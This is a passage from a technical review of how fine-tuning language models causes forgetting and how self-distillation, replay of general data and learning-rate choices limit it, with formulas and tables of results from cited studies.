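The teacher moves about the same total amount over ten steps in the second and third rows, but in the third row it stays fixed between updates. A teacher that changes constantly can pass random errors to the student, absorb them back and reinforce them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a slowly moving teacher worked better than a frozen one, so the best schedule may depend on the task and model.

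### Why on-policy samples don't guarantee a small change

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more forgetting from self-distillation than from reinforcement learning. Let $P_0$ be the starting model's distribution over answers, $P_B$ the distribution that results from following the teacher at every token, and $Q^\dagger$ the distribution closest to the starting model with the same success rate as $P_B$. Then

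$$\text{KL}(P_B\,\|\,P_0)=\text{KL}(Q^\dagger\,\|\,P_0)+\text{KL}(P_B\,\|\,Q^\dagger).$$

The last term is the extra distance caused by the teacher's preferences, and it can't be negative. In the earlier example, the starting model gave 0.6 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.3 to wrong answers. Suppose the teacher has seen B and leads the student to give 0.2 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to wrong answers. The student's distribution is then 1.03 nats from the starting model. The closest distribution that is also right 90% of the time keeps the 6:1 ratio between A and B and is only 0.12 nats away.

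The student's samples determine where the teacher's feedback applies, but the content of that feedback still comes from the teacher. If the feedback favors the example's layout or line of reasoning, it can change the student more than correctness requires.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the extra distance is in practice. It could be small, as the 0.68-nat teacher in the tool-use experiment suggests. The prediction of more forgetting also depends on the KL law, which was much weaker in Chen and colleagues' results than in the toy network.

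### Lower scores in reasoning models

Self-distillation can also damage the ability it is supposed to teach. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models trained on maths problems, and the teacher was given full correct solutions. When tested on three maths competitions, all five did worse than before, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

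To find the cause, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers.

| Teacher | Average maths score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2 |
| Same model, shown the solution | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, not shown the solution | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, shown the solution | 35.0 |

A stronger teacher helped the student, but not when the researchers showed the teacher the solution. All the trained models learned from answers of at most 4,096 tokens and could write up to 38,912 tokens in the tests, so the short training answers alone can't explain the difference.

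A likely explanation is that a teacher with the solution doesn't need to explore. Words such as "wait" or "maybe" often appear where a model has several plausible next steps. Because the teacher had the solution, it was more certain of the next step and discouraged these words, even though the student still needed to check its work. After training, the students wrote shorter answers with fewer signs of checking and backtracking. When answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the students often did as well as before or better, but they lost that advantage when they could write more.

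Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm, and so did turning off long reasoning during training. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1% before training, 59.0% after training with long reasoning off, and 53.2% after training with it on. The models still reasoned at length in the tests.

These losses seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' result for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which lost the least of the five models in the maths tests. On medical questions, self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on answers without reasoning lowered it to 23.5%. But the model's medical answers averaged about 4,600 tokens before training, far below the limit in the maths tests. Medical questions may also depend more on knowledge than on trying several approaches. Developers of reasoning models should therefore test them at the answer length that users will allow.

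### When the model can't yet do the task

Self-distillation also struggles when the student's own attempts are poor. The teacher must then predict what follows a wrong answer, which may provide little useful guidance. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), in which the student doesn't write anything during training. Both copies read the reference answer token by token, but only the teacher has seen the whole answer in advance. For a reference answer $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

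$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,y^*_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right).$$

Here, if the teacher gives some probability to a synonym of the reference token, the student learns to do so too, whereas SFT treats every alternative to that token as wrong. The table shows accuracy on tool use, followed by the average of five general tests.

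| Model | Start | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

On-policy self-distillation left Llama 17.5 points worse at tool use than before training, even though its general average didn't change. A small drop in the general average therefore doesn't show that a method works. Llama's biology score also fell from 70.8% to 43.9%, though it improved in chemistry and physics. Llama started with a better tool-use score than either smaller Qwen model, so poor first attempts can't be the whole explanation.

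All four models learned more with GCD than with SFT, but their general scores were less than a point higher. On-policy self-distillation preserved general ability best in three of the models. This suggests that the teacher's more flexible targets help mainly with learning, while the student's own samples do more to prevent forgetting. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, whose instruction-following score fell from 40.8 to 17.1 with on-policy self-distillation.

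### Limiting the teacher's influence

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, keep the student's own samples but don't make it copy the teacher completely. At each token, their method mixes the student's distribution $P$ with the teacher's distribution $T$:

$$Q(v)=\frac{P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1-\lambda}\,T(u)^{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the target is the student's current prediction, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the target is about 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The second token becomes the most likely, but the other two remain possible.

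The developer doesn't set $\lambda$ directly. The method defines a measure of how strongly a target favours the tokens that the teacher prefers,

$$I(Q)=\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{P(v)},$$

and sets a required level for it. The software then finds the value of $\lambda$ that reaches this level at each token. Among all the targets that do so, the resulting mixture is the closest to the student.

Many small steps can still add up to a large change, because the student itself moves during training. The full loss at each token therefore includes a second term that ties the student to a frozen copy of the starting model:

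$$\ell_t=\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mu\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{start}}\,\|\,P).$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the tie. Khamis and colleagues tested four models on two tasks each. Their method scored higher on the target task than ordinary on-policy self-distillation in seven of the eight cases and matched it in the other. On general tests, 73% of its results were within half a point of the starting model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. It also had the largest average improvement on ten further tests of maths and coding. The tie requires more computation, because the student, the teacher and the frozen starting model must all run on every answer.

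## How much general data should be mixed into the training set?

The right share of general data depends on which abilities the developer wants to keep, where the general data come from and how long training lasts. In published experiments on replay, the share ranges from 1% of the mixture to more than half. For an instruction-tuned model whose training data are secret, text the model generates itself is often a better choice than a public dataset, but it doesn't always preserve instruction following.

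### What a replay share means

Suppose the training program draws each sequence from the general data with probability $p$ and from the domain data otherwise. The expected loss is then a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}+p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}.$$

Replay adds the second term to the ordinary SFT loss. If a change in the weights lowers the domain loss by 0.05 and raises the general loss by 0.5, it raises the total by 0.005 when $p=0.1$, so training discourages it. When $p=0.01$, the same change lowers the total by about 0.045, and training favours it. A small share of general data can still be enough to preserve general capabilities if some other change lowers the domain loss without affecting the loss on general text.

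For general data to make up a share $p$ of the training set, $D$ domain tokens require $\frac{p}{1-p}D$ general tokens. The table assumes 2,000 domain examples of 300 tokens each, or 600,000 domain tokens.

| Replay share | General tokens | General examples of 300 tokens | Training steps, compared with no replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,100 | 20 | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 66,700 | 222 | 1.11 times |
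| 50% | 600,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| 83% | 2,929,000 | 9,765 | 5.9 times |

Some papers give the amount of general data relative to the domain set rather than as a share of the mixture. General data equal to 10% of the domain set makes up about 9% of the mixture, and at a 1:1 ratio it makes up 50%.

The share of general data can also differ from its weight in the loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) add a replay loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the domain loss. By default, their replay batch is a quarter of the size of the domain batch, so general text makes up 20% of the sequences. With $\lambda=10$, the setting they use for strong protection, the replay loss has ten elevenths of the total weight, so describing this as "20% replay" would make it sound much milder than it is.

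### A scaling law for forgetting

The 1% figure comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. In each fine-tuning run, they trained all of a model's weights on one of 12 other kinds of text, such as court documents, emails or computer code. They varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay share from 0 to 5% across 1,500 runs. For each run, they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out domain text.

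Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on the pretraining text. This formula fitted the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}=\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of unique domain tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the replay share. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of domain data because the model trains for longer before its domain loss stops improving. Larger models forget less. For legal text, ten times as much data multiplies the middle term by 2.3, while doubling the model's size divides it by 1.7.

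In the formula, replay has an effect like that of adding parameters. A replay share of $p$ divides the middle term by $(1+Bp)^\alpha$, and the size of this effect varies greatly between kinds of text.

| Fine-tuning text | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Reduction with 1% replay | Reduction with 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 times | 93 times |
| Biomedical papers | 474 | 0.69 | 3.3 times | 9.1 times |
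| Legal text | 263 | 0.78 | 2.7 times | 7.9 times |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |

Text least like the pretraining data causes the most forgetting and benefits most from replay. For law and medicine, 1% replay removes well over half of the middle term, and 5% removes around 90%. Replay cannot remove $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and would raise the loss slightly even if the model trained only on its old data.

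The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss. Most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, so the error is larger as a percentage of the rise in loss.

Protecting the old loss took little text. One run reached its lowest domain loss after about 1,800 steps, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At 1%, that comes to

$$0.01\times1{,}800\times32\times1{,}024\approx590{,}000$$

general tokens. When the researchers limited the supply of general text and trained for a long time, the smallest model began to memorise the repeated passages and forgot more of the rest. A small share should therefore still consist of varied text.

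### Why 1% may not preserve instruction following

Bethune and colleagues measured loss on web text in models that had not been trained to follow instructions. A chat model learns this later, from different data. After fine-tuning, it can therefore stop answering in the format a user asks for, even if it still predicts web pages as well as before.

Fine-tuning can make instruction following collapse while other abilities stay almost unchanged. In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10,000 examples of five tasks, including translation and summarisation. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, slipped from 47.2% to 46.7%, but its score on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, fell from 44.6% to 0.7%. *SelfAug* (2025) also found that fine-tuning models to use retrieved documents harmed instruction following in particular.

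The 1% result is good evidence about loss on pretraining text, but it doesn't show what share of general data is needed to keep a chat model useful. Finding that share requires a test of instruction following, and the replay data probably needs to include some instructions.

### When replay improves the target task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in general data, known as replay, can improve performance in the domain. Developers usually see general data as a drawback because it takes up training steps that could go to the domain. The study pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, maths or code. Kotha and Liang first tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the domain data, so that they compared replay with a strong baseline.

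They report the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times more domain data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay share, this was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. Fine-tuning on 4 million instruction tokens with replay therefore matched fine-tuning on about 7.5 million without it. Code benefited little, and too much replay soon made its loss worse.

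Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. Fine-tuning begins with a sudden jump in the loss, which replaying general data slightly reduces. The model can also overfit a small domain set, and general data makes that harder. They illustrate overfitting with a linear regression that has 400 input variables. With fewer than 400 new data points, the regression fits the noise in them, and mixing in old points reduces the error.

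Two experiments with Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the effect also occurs in practice. The instruction-tuned version learned to operate websites from human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instructions improved it by up to 4.5%. Mixing in general instructions worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. The base version learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replaying general web text improved its answers to Basque reasoning questions by up to 2%.

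The researchers chose both tasks because they were probably rare in Llama's earlier training. In their small models, replay stopped helping with code when three quarters of the code had already appeared in pretraining. A model may therefore gain less from replay when its pretraining already covered the field well. Unsuitable general data can also do harm, as it did to Qwen3-8B in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

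### Replay doesn't replace early exposure

Domain data can help more if the model trains on some of it before fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang also tested this, using a single learning-rate schedule throughout training. Replay alone improved data efficiency by 2.06 times for instructions and 1.85 times for maths. Also moving some of the domain data to the earlier stage raised these gains to 4.80 and 2.49 times. For code, replay alone achieved the full gain of 1.53 times.

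Replay doesn't close this gap even at a larger scale. Models with 1 billion parameters whose pretraining data included symbolic music reached a lower loss on held-out music after fine-tuning than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. This was true even when only the second group had replay, at 10% or 20%. However, repeating a very small domain set throughout pretraining leads to overfitting.

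Few developers can change how a model was pretrained. Those who can, or who are choosing between open models, benefit from knowing how much of the field the pretraining data covered.

### When the original data are unavailable

Most companies that release a model's weights don't release its training data. The easiest substitute is a public instruction dataset, but some of these lower general test scores more than others. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) mixed each of eight public datasets with private medical questions and trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on each mixture for one epoch. General data made up 83% of every mixture. The starting model averaged 39.0 on four general tests. After training, the average ranged from 38.8 with Evol-Instruct to 35.9 with GenQA.

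Most of the losses were in maths. With GenQA, the score on the hardest MATH problems fell from 23.3 to 15.4. However, seven of the eight sets slightly raised the IFEval score. The choice of general data can therefore determine which abilities the model keeps.

As an alternative, Ding and Wang use **reconstructed instructions**. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continues by writing a plausible request. These requests are meant to resemble the ones the model trained on. For each of the 100,000 requests collected, Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write three answers each, and the same three models score all nine. The highest-scoring answer goes into the training set.

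This brought the average to 39.2, slightly above the starting model. The whole gain came from IFEval, and the other three scores fell by 0.05 points or less. A simpler version, in which Llama wrote one unfiltered answer to each request, scored 38.8, the same as the best public set. Choosing the best of several Llama answers raised the score to 39.1, so GPT-4 and Qwen added little.

Ding and Wang report no medical scores and no run without general data, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting the method prevented or whether the model learned any medicine. The very low learning rate (0.000001) would also have limited the damage from any dataset.

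**Self-written dialogues** start in the same way, but the model being trained also writes all the answers. Sun and colleagues used this method, with no filtering, on five chat models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. For the two Llama 2 models, which don't respond well to a bare marker, they asked for questions about everyday life instead. They mixed 10,000 dialogues with the 10,000 task examples and compared the result with the same amount of public data. These are the scores after full fine-tuning, with UltraChat as the public set:

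| Model and test (%) | Start | Tasks only | Plus UltraChat | Plus own dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GSM8K maths | 75.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, IFEval | 61.1 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GSM8K maths | 82.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, IFEval | 74.1 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K maths | 23.0 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
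| Llama 2 7B Chat, IFEval | 44.6 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 25.1 |

Across all models, tests and training methods, the dialogues gave the best result in 40 of 50 comparisons, usually without lowering scores on the five tasks. But in nine of the ten IFEval comparisons, the score was still below the starting model's, and both Llama 2 models lost a large part of their ability. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they describe the results as comparable to the original model.

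The effect of replay depended on which model generated the dialogues. Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA, scored 74.2% on GSM8K when it replayed its own dialogues and 72.8% with dialogues from the much stronger Llama 3 70B. With dialogues from Qwen2.5 7B it scored only 62.4%, which was worse than with no replay (65.6%). The 70B model's dialogues preserved instruction following better than the 8B model's own, at 60.8% compared with 57.6%.

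The subject of the dialogues mattered much less. Only about 5% of Llama's dialogues involved maths, logic or code. When the researchers removed these, the GSM8K score barely changed, at 73.7%. This suggests that much of the loss came from a change in style or answer format, which dialogues on any subject could prevent if written in the model's usual style.

**Text generated from an empty prompt** needs no chat format. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) give the model only the start-of-text token and let it continue from there. If the samples follow the starting model's own distribution $p_0$, the ordinary loss on them equals $\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ plus a constant, so training on them penalises the model for moving away from $p_0$. The samples match $p_0$ only approximately, partly because the researchers exclude the least likely tokens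 when sampling.

OLMo-1B, a base model with public pretraining data, was fine-tuned on maths problems. The table shows results for 1:1 mixtures of maths and general data, with every model trained for the same number of steps.

| Added data | General tests (%) | GSM8K maths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Real pretraining data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
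| Model's own answers to the maths questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Text from an empty prompt | 27.4 | 26.0 |

OLMo's own answers to the maths questions did badly because it could solve almost none of the problems. Most questions therefore appeared in the mixture with a wrong solution as well as a right one.

It is harder to explain why real pretraining data did worse than the model's imitation of it. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real web text is noisier. With a model of 205 million parameters, Marek and colleagues found real and self-generated text about equally good, so the advantage of self-generated text may not be general. OLMo's MMLU score was no better than guessing before fine-tuning, so that part of the general average could not measure forgetting.

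The method also worked when R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, trained on 32,000 medical examples. Ordinary SFT raised its average medical score from 41.6% to 48.1% but lowered its score on the AIME maths competition from 45.0% to 35.8%. With the added text, the medical score was 52.5% and the AIME score was 51.7%. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.0% to 43.4% after ordinary SFT and was only slightly higher, at 44.4%, with the added text. After ordinary SFT, the model corrected itself about half as often in its medical answers, and the added text reversed most of that drop.

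### Copying predictions instead of text

Marek and colleagues tested the effect of taking general data from another model's training set. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, using about 200,000 examples. For replay, they mixed in either text that Llama wrote from an empty prompt or Olmo 3's pretraining data. They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

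Ordinary training on the Olmo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was learning a second unfamiliar set of texts on top of the first. Forgetting almost disappeared when the researchers used the same data with a different loss, $\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, measured at each token. Like the penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, this loss compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy, rather than training the model to predict the text.

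With this penalty, the Olmo data worked as well as Llama's own text. A developer who has only mismatched general data can therefore still use it, but this requires running a second copy of the model during training. On self-generated text, both losses have the same average gradient, but the penalty is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of one sampled token. However, the three tests don't measure instruction following, and text generated from an empty prompt looks like web pages and code rather than conversations.

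### Limited capacity and the learning rate

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on more Spanish with a KL penalty. The model pretrained on less data improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English, however strong the penalty was.

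Small commercial models may be closer to the second case, since some have trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and none directly measured how much information a model had stored. If a small model keeps forgetting even as the replay share rises, trying a larger model is a reasonable next step.

Replay also affects the choice of learning rate. In the small models, lowering the rate reduced forgetting, but halving it roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. With replay, the model could train at a high rate and still forget little. This saves the most computation when training is long. For a few hundred examples, a low learning rate may be simpler than replay.

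### Why published shares differ

The published figures are hard to compare because the 1% result concerns the loss on web text, while the larger shares come mostly from tests of specific abilities. Several of the larger shares are also the amounts the researchers chose to test, not the smallest amounts that would work. Ding and Wang used 83% throughout, and the lowest share that Sun and colleagues tested was 20%.

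Between these extremes, *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter, 2025) recommends 5% to 10% general data, or replay. The researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B on synthetic reasoning puzzles, such as working out where a person in a short story has gone. They tried five replay shares, from 5% to 25%, and five training lengths, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. Shares above 10% gave no meaningful benefit on eight general tests, but the researchers didn't test any share between zero and 5%.

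They had also planned to include GSM8K among the general tests, but educational web text did not preserve the model's maths score. Adding a small amount of maths data to the replay set largely solved the problem. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that dialogues without maths protected GSM8K scores. Their chat models may have mainly needed to keep their usual way of answering, which was present in their own dialogues but not in web text. If one ability keeps declining, adding examples of it to the replay data is more promising than raising the overall share of replay data.

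What the researchers held constant matters as well. Bansal and Sanghavi kept the number of steps fixed, so more general data meant less training on maths:

| Generated text, relative to domain set | Share of mixture | General tests (%) | GSM8K maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| 200% | 67% | 27.8 | 22.5 |

A 9% share gave most of the protection, and shares above 33% only reduced the maths score. Sun and colleagues instead kept all the task examples and trained for longer as they added dialogues. Their GSM8K score generally kept rising with more dialogues, but performance on the five tasks fell sharply once dialogues exceeded 1.25 per task example, or 56% of the mixture.

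If training has several stages, the timing of replay may matter too. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, school maths and competition maths in turn. Replaying a constant sample of the earlier data raised the average score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Their method uses each old example's loss and the time since its last replay to estimate how well the model has retained it. It replays poorly retained examples more often and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays. This raised the average score by 1.9 to 2.4 points.

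### Choosing a share with a small sweep

Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest first choosing the learning rate with 20% replay and 100 million tokens, then comparing replay shares of 5%, 10% and 15% at 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion tokens. A developer with a few thousand question-answer pairs has far less data and needs to test a different range of shares. Four runs, with shares of 0%, 5%, 20% and 50%, cover most of the published results. The 0% run is essential because it shows whether the model forgets anything without replay.

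Each run should make the same number of passes through the domain data, so that a lower target score doesn't simply reflect less domain training. The developer then measures the target gain on real questions and tests instruction following separately from knowledge, maths and coding. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Replay share | Target gain (points) | Drop in instruction following (points) | Drop on other general tests (points) |
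|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| 5% | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 20% | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Here 20% is the best choice. A developer who looked only at the other general tests might have chosen 5% and released a model that often ignored its instructions. On 200 validation questions, the three-point difference in target gain between 20% and 50% is only six answers, so the closest runs are worth repeating with different random seeds. If no share gives an acceptable result, the developer can repeat the sweep with another source of general data. In Ding and Wang's experiment, changing only the source moved the general average by 3.3 points.

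## How far should fine-tuning be allowed to move the weights?

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to limit forgetting, and on many tasks it reduces the target gain only slightly. It works less well when the model has a lot to learn, such as new facts or long reasoning, so researchers have also tried rates that change during training, low-rank updates and penalties on weight change. How far the weights move is a poor predictor of how much a model forgets, and it matters less than the path they take.

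### What the learning rate controls

Each training step changes the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,u_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_t$ is the direction that the optimiser computes from the gradient. AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Each weight therefore usually moves by about $\eta$ at most, however large the gradient is. At a rate of 0.000001 (1e-6), 1,000 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.001, and usually move it less because some steps cancel out.

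The number of steps depends on the batch size. Two epochs on 10,000 examples take 78 steps with batches of 256 and 1,250 steps with batches of 16. A learning rate therefore means little without the batch size and the number of epochs.

### A fivefold cut in the rate

Lin and colleagues compared two learning rates on MedCalc, the set of medical calculations. At each rate, they kept the checkpoint with the best medical score, then measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school maths and coding.

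| Model | Medical score at 5e-6 (%) | Medical score at 1e-6 (%) | General score at 5e-6 (%) | General score at 1e-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 55.8 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 69.2 |

With the lower learning rate, scores were 2.4 points lower on the medical task but 31 points higher on general ability. Gemma did slightly better on the medical task at the lower rate, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 5 points lower.

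The same pattern appeared on ESCI, a set of 49,000 shopping queries paired with products, where the model decides whether each product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Training on the label alone, without written reasoning, worked about as well at a learning rate of 5e-6 as at 1e-6.

Their theoretical argument fixes the improvement on the domain data, $\Delta$, and bounds the rise in loss on general data:

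$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}\leq k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of each step's change to the model's predictions, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound never reaches zero. A second result is that the largest step that keeps forgetting within a chosen limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of unlikely tokens per example. If a reasoning trace has 16 unlikely tokens and a bare label has one, training on the label allows steps four times as large, which fits the ESCI result.

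Both results are bounds on what could happen rather than predictions. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also object that the argument assumes a cap on how much each step changes the model, and that its approximation errors add up over the extra steps a lower learning rate requires.

### The same loss by a different route

A model trained at a low learning rate might forget less only because it has learned less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter base models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates and measured general ability with six tests. All the models lost some ability, but at any given training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost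 more.

To see why, the researchers measured the angle between the main directions of the model's internal activations before and after training. This angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the activations by 0.01 radians, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.16 and rotates them by 0.02 radians. Lowering the loss by 0.8 then takes eight small steps, which rotate the activations by 0.08 radians in total, or five large steps, which rotate them by 0.10 radians.

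The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints from the same pretraining run. The later checkpoints were better before fine-tuning but could end up worse on general tasks afterwards, a result that Rofin and colleagues later set out to explain. This supports the idea that stronger models can lose more in fine-tuning, and does so more directly than comparisons between different model families.

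Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, which they say leaves the model in a "sharper" region, where a small change in the weights raises the loss quickly. Consistent with this, Marek and colleagues found that among 6-million-parameter models pretrained to the same loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less when fine-tuned. They also found that lowering the fine-tuning learning rate had diminishing returns, and that below a certain point it only made training longer.

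### Did earlier comparisons use the wrong rate?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on off-policy data came from poorly chosen training settings. They repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, in which using SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B general knowledge caused a 38.5-point drop on other tests. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no drop on the other tests.

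They then ran SFT and on-policy self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. They chose the best run first by target gain minus general drop, and then by target gain alone. Each cell gives the target gain, then the general drop, in points.

| Task and method | Chosen by gain minus drop | Chosen by gain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
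| Chemistry, self-distillation | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.7 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| US bar exam, self-distillation | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

In chemistry, choosing by domain gain alone raised SFT's domain score by 2.2 points but lowered its general ability by 7.1. A developer who looked only at the domain score would not have noticed the loss.

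On the bar exam, SFT still trailed self-distillation after tuning. When the researchers allowed general scores to drop by at most 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on legal questions, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. On-policy training still has an advantage on some tasks, though a smaller one than earlier comparisons suggested. The tool-use result is the least certain, because the test had only 97 questions and the researchers used them both to choose the settings and to report the scores.

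Most of the drop in general capabilities came from tests in which the model writes an answer, such as coding, maths, instruction following and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a developer who relies on them could miss most of the drop.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require general tests. They tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these differed noticeably between runs with and without severe forgetting.

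Without such a sign, they suggest a short search:

1. Start with the smallest batch size, such as 16, and a rate in the middle of the range.
2. If the general drop exceeds 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise, try a higher one. Keep halving the range until no rates remain.
3. Take the run with the best gain minus drop, and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. Stop if it doesn't help.

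This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam were 2.7 points worse than the best on the combined measure. Three general tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choices as the full set of nine categories. A developer should still add a test of instruction following.

### When a low rate learns too little

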